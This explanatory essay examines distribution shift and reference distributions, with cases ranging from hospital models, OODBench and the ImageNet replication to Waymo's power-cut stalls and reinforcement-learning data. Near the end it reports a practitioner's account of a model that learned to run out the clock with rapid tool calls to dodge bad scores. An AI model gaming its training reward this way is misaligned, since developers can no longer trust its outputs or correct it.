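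Later work supports the pattern but does not settle how common it is. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025) expands the same study to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shift is still the most prevalent kind. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 7,650 pairs by training on each of 51 state-level areas and testing on the other 50, for three census tasks. They conclude that these shifts consist mainly of concept shift. However, their plots show only the 500 pairs with the largest concept shift, out of 2,550 for each task, and their main text gives no percentage for the whole set. Concept shift would look dominant in such a selection even if it were modest in most of the other pairs.

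Zeng and colleagues provide evidence that the diagnosis is useful. They adjusted a model with 32 labelled cases from the deployment area. In the insurance task, this improved its score by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest concept shift. This fits the diagnosis, because new labels should help most where the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

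Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) reached a seemingly different result in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which tested 19 kinds of model on 15 tasks. A model's accuracy on its training distribution and the change in how common each outcome was together accounted for 99% of the variation in deployment accuracy. This finding is compatible with label shift, but also with a change in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because either can make outcomes more or less common. Methods designed to withstand label shift did not close the gap between training and deployment accuracy, which also counts against label shift as the whole explanation. The tasks were different too. Gardner and colleagues divided their data by variables such as insurance type, school and disability status, as well as by region, and dividing data differently can lead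 to a different diagnosis.

### Training stages as separate references

For a general-purpose model, the reference also depends on which training stage is chosen. Developers of language models typically pretrain a model on a broad collection of text, then tune it on instructions paired with good responses, and often train it further on people's preferences between responses. Each stage has its own data, so a request that is ordinary at one stage can be unusual at another.

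Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define out-of-distribution inputs relative to training stages. An input is out-of-distribution for a given stage if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution in some specified sense, such as having a probability below a set threshold. It is out-of-distribution for the whole model if this holds for at least one stage relevant to the task.

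Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format. The model may have seen plenty of similar code in pretraining but no instructions in that format during instruction tuning. If it fails, they class this as a failure to follow instructions, not a lack of knowledge, and the two call for different responses. A developer could check the diagnosis by rewriting the instruction in a common format. If the model then succeeds, it had the knowledge and the format caused the failure. If it still fails, the developer has reason to look at the pretraining data or the difficulty of the task. Like the check with wheat fields, this one changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

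Wang and colleagues also classify a stage's distribution by how well an analyst can observe it. It is *fully observable* if the analyst has a representative sample, *partially observable* if the analyst has only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and *unobservable* if the analyst has no sample. Pretraining data are often partially observable or unobservable, since many developers do not disclose them.

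Partial observability is less of an obstacle for the limited view than for the view that the reference is exact. The second hospital can make its forecast without the first hospital's records. It needs only a short table of the first hospital's error rates for younger, frail older and other older patients, along with its own proportions of each. However, the table would be useless if it left out the important variable, and the relevant variables are much harder to list for language models. In their position paper, Wang and colleagues give definitions and arguments but do not measure how well stage-by-stage references predict failures.

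### Variables chosen after the failure

Critics can object that so much freedom makes the view empty. If analysts may choose the variables after a failure, they can always find a difference between training and deployment to blame. In the extreme case, an analyst adds the name of the hospital to each record. No input then occurs in both training and deployment, so the relation between input and outcome can't differ between them. By definition, every failure then counts as covariate shift rather than concept shift.

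This trick is easy to detect because it leaves no overlap between the two hospitals' data, and Cai and colleagues state that their decomposition is invalid without overlap. Frailty is a better explanation because both hospitals have frail patients, so the first hospital can measure the model's error on them before the second uses the model.

Less extreme cases are more troublesome. If an analyst tests twenty variables unrelated to the errors, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to matter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the analyst found frailty through such a search, its fit with the observed 22.5% would be weak evidence.

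The natural reply is to fix the variables in advance. Before deployment, the hospitals would record the variables (age and frailty), the loss (the share of wrong diagnoses), and the forecast (22.5%, with a margin for sampling error). If the observed rate were 30%, age and frailty would leave 7.5 percentage points unexplained. The analyst could still propose another variable, such as diabetes, but would have to test it at a third hospital.

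The tasks that Gardner and colleagues assembled partly support this view. For each task, they name the variable that separates training from deployment, such as the source of admission for a model that predicts which diabetic patients will return to hospital. Anyone who uses the benchmark therefore knows the reference before testing a model. But they kept only tasks on which well-tuned models showed a significant performance gap, so the collection can't show how often a variable named in advance leads to a drop.

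A list of variables can be fixed in advance and still be incomplete. Reddy and colleagues argue that no finite set of recorded variables can fully remove the ambiguity that hidden factors create. An incomplete list is still useful to the hospitals because it gives a forecast that may fail, and they can use the size of the error to judge how much the list leaves out. But they can say only that the relation between patients and disease has changed given age and frailty, not that it has changed in any absolute sense.

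The choice of training stages can be abused in the same way. Wang and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution if it is unlikely under any relevant stage, so adding a stage or raising a threshold can only increase the number of inputs that qualify. A developer who decides afterwards which stages were relevant could describe almost any failure as a shift. Wang and colleagues propose benchmarks that label each input with the reference distribution it violates. These labels would meet the objection only if someone assigned them before seeing the model's answers, with thresholds already set, and had enough of each stage's data to tell what was unusual in it.

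## The view that general-purpose models need a different reference

Wang and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution if it is sufficiently improbable at some relevant stage of training. Applying that definition requires knowing how probable the input was, and sceptics doubt that anyone can know this for a general-purpose model. They argue that a model trained on much of the web has no clear line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that open-ended use has no settled distribution to compare with the training data. They would instead judge a deployed system against the conditions in which its maker has declared it fit to operate.

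### No agreed line between inside and outside

The two imagined teams at the camera traps disagreed about whether a new camera was out-of-distribution, but each could say in one sentence where it drew the line. That line is much harder to state for large language models. According to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), out-of-distribution detection used to mean finding test inputs that were absent from the training data, but this boundary is "blurry" for models trained on broad and varied web text.

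*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports the same difficulty and avoids it by using a toy model. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4, and fed it the text one character at a time. They expected the stories to contain no typing errors, so they could move inputs outside the training distribution by misspelling a chosen share of the words. "Outside" has a clear meaning for this model, but the same sentences would not be unusual for a model trained on the web, which contains misspellings of every kind.

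Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to define which inputs are out-of-distribution for large models in *OODBench*, a test for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They argue that researchers can no longer build such a test from categories missing from the training data, because these models learn from open-ended collections that nobody can list by category. Most developers also keep the data private. *OODBench* therefore counts an object in a picture as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the main content of the scene or appears in an unusual form.

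To find such objects, Lin and colleagues used two older models that score how well a picture matches a description. An object became a candidate if its score was low or if a wrong label scored higher, and people then checked a sample of the candidates. The hard set contains the candidates that both models picked, and the easier set contains those that only one picked. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a given object. Most of the ten models tested were 20 to 30 points less accurate on the hard set than on ordinary pairs of pictures and objects. GPT-4o, the best closed model tested but no longer a recent one, lost 26 points.

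These results show that the models overlook certain objects, but they are weak evidence that the objects lie outside the training distribution. Some of the pictures come from COCO, a public collection that developers often use for training, though OODBench takes them from the part reserved for validation. A harder task can also look like a shift, as with the densely planted wheat. A small object at the edge of a street scene may be hard to see however many street scenes a model has trained on.

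For models with published training data, Lin and colleagues compared picture-text pairs, selected by the same rules, with the training data and found negligible overlap. They could not do this for closed models, so they took a significant drop in accuracy, similar in size to the drop in open models, as evidence that the items were out-of-distribution. Using that conclusion to explain the drop would be circular.

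All of these papers keep the concept of out-of-distribution inputs, so the sceptics claim more than their evidence supports. But each paper defines the concept differently. OODBench counts a clear photograph of a street with a barely visible bicycle in one corner as out-of-distribution, even if the model trained on thousands of similar photographs. The older definition would not count it, because it covers only inputs absent from training.

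### No warranted distribution for open-ended use

The second argument concerns deployment. At the second hospital, the mix of younger and older patients depended on the area and would have been the same whichever model the hospital used. But in a conversation with a chatbot, the user's next message depends partly on the model's last reply. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, add that the user's own choices, the design of the interface and the surrounding workflow also have an influence. They argue that being able to write down a probability distribution over all possible conversations gives no reason to expect future conversations to follow it.

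The structure of a conversation makes the problem clear. Let x_t be the user's message at turn t, r_t the model's reply, and h_t everything before that turn. The probability of a whole conversation is then

P(conversation) = Π_t u(x_t | h_t) · f(r_t | h_t, x_t),

where u describes how users write their messages and f describes how the model replies. Since h_t includes the model's earlier replies, replacing the model changes which messages arrive later, even if u stays the same. The distribution of inputs is no longer independent of the system under test.

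Suppose two medical chatbots serve the same users, with the same illnesses, and each gives unsafe advice to 5% of users who mention their medication and 25% of those who do not. Chatbot A asks about medication and 80% of its users mention it, while chatbot B does not ask and only 10% mention it. If a company tests B on messages that users sent to A, it will expect unsafe advice in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9% of cases. In B's own conversations, the rate will be 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 25% = 23%.

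Mukundan and colleagues cite experiments in which the user made a similar difference. In a preregistered study by Bean and colleagues (2026), 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out information or did not follow good recommendations, and some models misinterpreted what users wrote. In another evaluation, by Draelos and colleagues (2026), doctors assessed 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions that patients had posted. They rated between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Mukundan and colleagues point out that these percentages do not estimate how often chatbots give unsafe advice in routine use. Such an estimate would require knowing which questions patients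 ask, and how often.

The argument shows only that a developer needs grounds for assuming a particular distribution of conversations, not that no distribution exists. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may provide those grounds. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge notes, for example, can sample its own notes and measure the error rate. For uses without such bounds, they recommend testing chosen scenarios and making narrower claims. They want regulators to require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, and evidence that the tests cover what is within those limits.

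### Declaring the conditions of use

Such limits would change the role of deployment conditions, which the standard account treats as a departure from training. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that these conditions are part of any claim about a deployed system's safety. For example, "This car is safe" is incomplete until someone adds where, when and in what weather. The paper proposes setting out an "evaluation contract" before comparing systems. The contract specifies the deployment conditions, the capability at issue, the outcome measured, the opportunities for failure, how the data were produced and the standard of comparison.

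Automated driving has the most developed version of this idea. The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 4 system does all the driving without human backup, but only within its *operational design domain*, the conditions under which its maker declares it fit to operate. A Level 5 system has no such restriction. Regulations from California's Department of Motor Vehicles use SAE Levels 3 to 5 to define an automated driving system.

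The manufacturer proposes the domain and the DMV reviews it. In a proposed rule, the California DMV (2025) also asked manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the domain. An adopted DMV rule requires at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain for most vehicles. This testing provides evidence about the declared domain, but little about rare conditions. If a car encountered a broken traffic light once every 10,000 miles, it would encounter about five in 50,000 miles.

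Medical-device regulation relies on a similar declaration. A manufacturer states what the device is for, called its *intended use*, and regulators assess the evidence for that use. That evidence can be narrow, as an example from Mukundan and colleagues shows. A model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina has a clear clinical target, and a 2016 study found it highly accurate compared with the judgement of eye specialists. This supports using the model to detect the disease in such photographs. Using it to decide on referral or treatment at a particular clinic would need further evidence, because the clinic's patients, image quality and procedures may differ.

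Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies the idea to training data. For high-risk systems, it requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Mukundan and colleagues note that the article also covers developers' assumptions about what their data measure and represent. A developer therefore starts with the intended use and asks whether the data are good enough for it, whereas the usual comparison takes the training data as given and asks how far deployment departs from them.

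A general-purpose model has no reference of its own, because its developer does not fix its uses in advance. Whoever puts the model to a particular use has to declare the reference, and that declaration covers the model together with its interface, its tools and the people who work with it. In Bourrat and Griffiths's schema, this changes both the unit being judged and the reference environment.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

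On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stood still in the city's streets that evening. These cars are not general-purpose models, but the case is unusually well documented and their declared domain is public.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the domain the DMV had approved a month before the power cut. The domain includes all types of road a taxi service might use, all speed limits, all hours of the day, and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. A map sets the geographical limits. Waymo may restrict service further at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather, but the statement does not specify when it must.

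Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days of the power cut, explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

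Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Signals began to fail around noon, but the company reported no notable problems at dark intersections for the first few hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the Commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

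Waymo cautions that the 1,593 stops include some caused by traffic or by other drivers. Neither of its accounts gives the number of stops at dark signals, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a car failed at one.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars obstructed three fire department responses, and one ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold. The agency concedes that its records were not designed to measure the effects of driverless cars, and that those effects are hard to separate from the effects of the power cut. One of the three obstructions happened at about 2:20 p.m., well before requests rose at 5 p.m., so the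 backlog may not explain it.

The conditions of that day compare with the declared domain as follows.

| Condition on 20 December | Place in the declared domain | Waymo's account |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco streets, afternoon and evening | Inside | Normal service area and hours |
| Dark traffic lights | Not mentioned | Cars treat them as four-way stops |
| Severe congestion | Not mentioned | Caused some of the stops |
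| Failure of mobile phone networks | Not mentioned | Not given as a cause |
| Backlog of requests for remote help | Not mentioned | Left some cars waiting at intersections |

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that phone networks also failed, and stressed the risk when driverless cars lose contact with their remote staff.

The California regulations help classify conditions that the declared domain does not mention, because they define the operational design domain as the one in which a system "is designed to properly operate". Waymo designed its cars to cross intersections with dark signals, so a single dark signal was inside the domain. The combination of conditions that evening is harder to classify. The declared domain limits each variable separately, so it allows every combination of permitted values, and on this reading the whole evening was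 inside. But Waymo told the Commission that the "combination of circumstances" was a novel challenge, and it had already acknowledged that its confirmation checks needed refining to match the current size of its fleet. If proper operation depends on prompt remote help, a power cut of this size took the cars outside the conditions they were designed for, although they crossed no declared limit.

Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. A power cut that produces eight requests a minute causes hardly any delay. One twice as large produces 16, so the backlog grows by six a minute. After half an hour, 180 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 18 minutes to reach the front. The delay arises because the cars share the same staff, even though no individual intersection has become harder and each car is doing what its designers intended. According to a commentary from Stanford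 Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled cars were blocking others, and clearing them may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

Waymo's remedies fit this diagnosis. It added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests for help. It did not describe either as retraining. Training may still have played some part, since a model that was more confident at dark signals would presumably have sent fewer requests, but the public record is not enough to measure its effect.

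San Francisco's transportation agency disagreed that the event was too novel to plan for. It replied that widespread power and communications failures will happen, whether companies call them "edge cases" or "novel challenges", and asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Regulators have since dealt with the problem separately from the declared domain. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), Commission staff asked Waymo in May 2026 for its procedures during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, ways of limiting disruption and messages to riders, and the Commission approved Waymo's expansion in August. The declared domain still does not mention dark signals or remote help.

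### Replies from the other views

Defenders of the limited view can answer that a declared domain is also a list of chosen variables. Road type, speed limit, weather, hour and area serve the same purpose as age and frailty at the hospitals, and the list can be incomplete in the same way. Waymo's domain left out the number of cars needing help at once, and nobody could have forecast the backlog from the variables it included. But the company fixes the variables before any failure by declaring them publicly.

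As an operating domain widens, fewer failures can count as departures from it. An earlier California DMV permit limited Waymo to roads with speed limits of 65 miles an hour or less, and allowed it to operate in rain and light fog. The 2025 domain covers all speed limits and all rain and fog. Similarly, few inputs are clearly outside the training data of a model trained on the web. Sceptics can accept this limitation. If a car stalls in conditions its maker has declared safe, the maker can't blame unfamiliar conditions, and a regulator may care more about responsibility than about the cause.

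Supporters of the exact view object instead that a list of permitted conditions contains no probabilities. "Day and night" describes both of the earlier camera-trap distributions, but the classifier's risk was much higher in the one with more night pictures, so the list alone isn't enough to predict the risk.

A declaration also doesn't show what a model has learned. Fergus's three camera-trap systems could all have had the same declared domain, yet one was far more accurate than the other two. A developer could have declared the CoinRun agent fit for levels with the coin in any position, and the agent would still have run past it.

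Tamang and colleagues also continue to judge language models against their training data. They hold that broad training makes these models fairly resistant to mild covariate shift, but that performance can fall abruptly after a severe one, such as a change to another language or to highly specialised jargon. If so, some inputs can be clearly inside or outside the training distribution even if its boundary is blurred. For example, if a model was trained on almost no text in a language, prompts in that language are far from its training distribution, whatever its developer has declared.

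Declared conditions cannot entirely replace the training distribution, because the rules based on them also refer to it. Article 10 requires developers to show that their training data are representative of the intended setting, which they cannot do without being able to describe those data.

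## Whether a training distribution can be specified

Researchers have run a real test that resembles the imaginary teams' dispute about the camera traps. If a training distribution is identifiable, a second team that follows the first team's instructions should collect data from the same distribution, and classifiers should do about equally well on both collections. In 2019, one group tested this with ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years.

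### Repeating ImageNet's recipe

The makers of ImageNet searched Flickr and other image search engines for pictures of each category, such as goldfish or thrones. They showed the results to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the pictures that a convincing majority judged to be correctly labelled. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated these steps in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to assemble 10,000 new test images. They took pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, closely followed the original instructions, and again showed workers grids of 48 pictures.

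Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% on the original test images to 72.2% on the new ones, and AlexNet, a much older network, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues split the change into three parts. Let S be the original test set, S′ the new one, D and D′ the distributions behind them, and err(S) the share of images in S that model f gets wrong. Then

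err(S′) − err(S) = [R_D(f) − err(S)] + [R_D′(f) − R_D(f)] + [err(S′) − R_D′(f)].

The last part is random variation in which new images were drawn, and with 10,000 of them it is unlikely to exceed one point. The first part is the effect of reusing the original test images. Developers had tuned their models against these images for years, so the models might have become specialized to them. If so, the newest models should have gained little on the new images, but each extra point of accuracy on the original images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not exclude an effect of reuse that harms all models equally, but they thought the middle part, a difference between D and D′, was the most likely cause. They had done their best to make D′ match D, but this was difficult because, they wrote, "we typically lack a precise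 definition of either distribution".

Recht and colleagues also measured how much the recipe leaves open. They built three test sets from one pool of Flickr pictures, each with a different rule based on *selection frequency*, the share of workers who pick out an image as an example of its category.

| Rule for choosing ten images per category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
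|---|---|---|
| Match the spread of selection frequencies among the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the images with the highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment. All three new sets fit the description "Flickr pictures that most workers consider correctly labelled", but accuracy on them differs by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy. A team that used the third rule would have reported a small improvement in accuracy, so it would have had no shift to explain.

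### A bias in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that workers were less likely to select the new images chosen under the first rule than the original ones, although the measured averages matched closely. That rule should have produced the fairest comparison, because the makers of ImageNet had filtered their pictures by a similar measure and selection frequency predicts how well classifiers do.

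The cause was the small number of workers per image. An image's true selection frequency is the rate at which workers in general would pick it, but Recht and colleagues had only about ten workers' answers for most images. An image that 60% of workers would pick can get eight votes out of ten by luck. Luck also affects the original images, but the errors do not cancel out because the two pools differ.

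Suppose there are only two kinds of picture: clear ones, which 90% of workers would pick, and murky ones, which 60% would pick. A clear picture has a 19.4% chance of getting exactly eight votes out of ten, and a murky one has a 12.1% chance. ImageNet's makers have already removed most murky pictures, so 85% of theirs are clear, compared with 30% of the Flickr candidates. Among pictures with eight votes, the share of clear ones is then

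- in ImageNet: 0.85 × 19.4 / (0.85 × 19.4 + 0.15 × 12.1) = 90%
- in the Flickr pool: 0.3 × 19.4 / (0.3 × 19.4 + 0.7 × 12.1) = 41%

On average, workers in general would pick an ImageNet picture with eight votes 87% of the time and a Flickr picture with eight votes 72% of the time. A researcher who replaces the first with the second therefore hasn't made an exact match, even though the vote counts are equal.

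Engstrom and colleagues derived a formula for a simple version of the problem. They assumed that true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters (α + 1, β) for ImageNet and (α, β) for the Flickr pool. If n workers judge each picture, the matched set has the distribution

n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr(s),

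where s is the true selection frequency. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the matched set is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered pool. Forty workers would raise the first share to 91%, but no finite number would raise it to 100%.

Recht and colleagues could not have detected this bias by comparing averages, because they would have used the same votes they had used for matching. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes from 40 workers per image. In these votes, the original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new images had previously averaged about two points higher than the originals. When Engstrom and colleagues matched images using the original votes from five workers instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise in the votes was responsible.

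They then used the second hospital's reweighting method, with selection frequency in place of age, to estimate how accurate the models would be if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ones. When they treated the 40-worker frequencies as exact, the average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced it to 4.6. Fitting a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5, so on this estimate selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

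The reanalysis supports the exact view, since a measurable difference explained most of a puzzling drop. But it was possible only because researchers already knew that selection frequency mattered and could measure it again. Selection frequency also varied between experiments. The original images averaged 71% in the first experiment and 85% in the second, which paid workers about twice as much and admitted only those with a good record. A description of ImageNet's distribution by selection frequency therefore has to include which workers were voting.

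The last 3.6 points have several possible causes, which the data cannot separate. Some workers are stricter than others, which probably adds more bias of the same kind. Standards may also have changed over the years. Workers in both periods had approved the original images, but only the later workers had approved the new ones. The rest may come from overuse of the original test set or some other difference between the two sets of images.

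### What language-model developers disclose

Recht and colleagues could at least follow ImageNet's published procedure for building the dataset, but outsiders rarely have an equivalent for a large language model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the two years aren't directly comparable because 55 of the questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and the list of companies was different. The range of scores may be more informative, from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

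A developer could get a perfect score on the index and still leave much of its training distribution unknown. For each way of acquiring data, such as licensing or human labour, it has to disclose only the five largest sources. It also has to disclose the mix of languages and the mix of subjects, but only separately. Suppose a developer reports that 1% of its text is in Swahili and 2% is about law. The share that is both could be anything from zero to 1%. An engineer would need that figure to tell whether Swahili legal questions are out-of-distribution.

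Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell whether a published score estimates the model's risk or partly measures its memory of the test.

Governments have begun to require disclosure, though at a similar level of detail. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027, according to the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" covering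 twelve kinds of information. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* notes that the law does not define how detailed the summary must be, and that developers may give the number of data points as a general range.

Compliance has been uneven. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz assessed five EU summaries and judged four adequate, including those for the open models Apertus and SmolLM. In March 2026 they could find none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

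Besides secrecy, another problem is that developers may not know their own data well. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office spent two years examining large developers of generative AI foundation models, ten of them according to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* recounts the office's finding that many of these developers do not sufficiently understand whether their training data contain personal information. Most properties that might matter in a deployment failure are more complex than whether a document contains personal information.

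### What a complete corpus leaves open

A few developers publish all their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo language models, which makes them fully observable in Wang and colleagues' sense. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces these models' output back to their training text, which runs to trillions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

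OLMoTrace relies on a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find a phrase, a program goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later in the alphabet, discards the other half, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. OLMoTrace uses the index to find the longest passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them.

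An engineer with this kind of access can answer questions that can't be answered for a closed model, such as whether a test question appeared in training. The limits come from OLMoTrace's reliance on exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports an experiment on code whose variables had been renamed, which a programmer would still consider the same code. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because every new name breaks the match.

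Matching can also reveal little about the decision in a model's answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to compare a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model's answers to moral questions with its training data. Little of the text matched word for word. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in its decision. An engineer who wanted to know whether a decision was typical of the training data would learn almost nothing from these matches.

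Even a complete record is still a dataset and, like the camera-trap images, fits more than one distribution. The most literal definition of the training distribution is the documents in the corpus, each weighted by how often the model trained on it. A record that includes the training schedule determines this distribution exactly. If 10% of the corpus is code and the developer runs through the code twice and everything else once, then code makes up 0.2/(0.9 + 0.2) = 18% of what the model trains on. But under this definition, any new sentence has probability zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in any corpus, so nearly every request of that length would be out-of-distribution, including those the model handles well.

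To give new text a probability, someone has to decide what the corpus is a sample of. One team might choose "pages that the same filters would have kept from the same crawl of the web". This definition is useful for some purposes, because the team can set aside a random part of the crawl and measure the model's risk on it. Another team might choose "everything people have written in English". Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks whether she can keep a dog. The second team would consider this an ordinary request. For the first team, whether it is ordinary depends on whether web pages contain private leases followed by questions about dogs, and on how similar a page has to be to count. Both teams can find supporting examples in the corpus, but those examples don't determine which definition is right.

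### Data that the model generates

A corpus at least stays the same while a model trains on it, but in reinforcement learning the data is generated during training. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts are the training data, so their distribution depends on the model. The earlier formula for the probability of a conversation still applies, with tools and test environments in place of the user, but f, the model's way of replying, changes with every update, and the distribution changes with it.

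Suppose an agent's use of a search engine rises steadily during training, from 20% of its attempts to 80%. Two engineers with the complete logs can still define the training distribution differently. One includes everything the agent met in training, so half of the attempts include search results. The other includes only the last stage, when the figure is close to 80%. If the agent searches in 80% of cases in deployment, only the first engineer reports a shift.

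The environment also adds features that nobody specified. In *Learning on the job*, a talk about training AI agents, Feng (2026) describes a run in which network problems made about 10% of tool calls fail. The model's responses became shorter and shorter, though the reward contained no penalty for length. Feng's explanation is that a longer attempt has more chances to hit a failure, and any failure can leave the attempt with no reward. If every failure did so, an attempt with five tool calls would avoid this outcome 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and one with 20 calls only 12% of the time.

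In another of Feng's examples, each attempt had a time limit, and the developers dropped attempts that ran out of time instead of scoring them as failures. A model with a hard problem could avoid a bad score by making many slow tool calls in quick succession until time ran out. Its output became increasingly unhelpful, and some of it was gibberish. Training can make timeouts more common even without rewarding them. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts at hard problems, fails in 70% and times out in 20%, and training halves the weight of the scored failures but leaves successes and timeouts unchanged, the weights become 10, 35 and 20. Timeouts then rise from 20% to 20/65, or about 31%, of attempts.

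These accounts come from one practitioner's talk, without published measurements or a comparison run on a working network, so the explanations are plausible but unproven. If they are right, two teams could start from the same model and use the same tasks and grader, yet train on different distributions because one had a better network. Their written specifications would be identical, so the specification would not identify the distribution. If the model trained on the worse network then gave curt, incomplete answers in a product where the tools work reliably, this would be a mismatch failure, but an engineer could recognise it as one only if somebody had kept the logs of failed calls.

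In a simulated environment, developers can at least return to the starting point and run the task again. Feng notes that a popular training method depends on this, because it compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. He expects more training to happen inside customers' own workflows, where developers often can't rerun a task. For example, a recorded support call shows how a customer reacted to one answer but not how she would have reacted to another. The developer has one sample from a distribution and can't draw another from the same starting point.

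### Where training ends

Training inside a customer's workflow also makes it harder to distinguish training from deployment. People usually have several differences in mind when they contrast the two, and some of these differences can hold without the others.

| Property | Usually in training | Usually in deployment | An exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Change | Stay fixed | A developer keeps fine-tuning a model that is already in use |
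| Mistakes | Cost little | Can cost a lot | An expensive robot damages itself while it is learning |
| Contact with the outside world | Restricted | Open | A model learns to answer questions by browsing the web |
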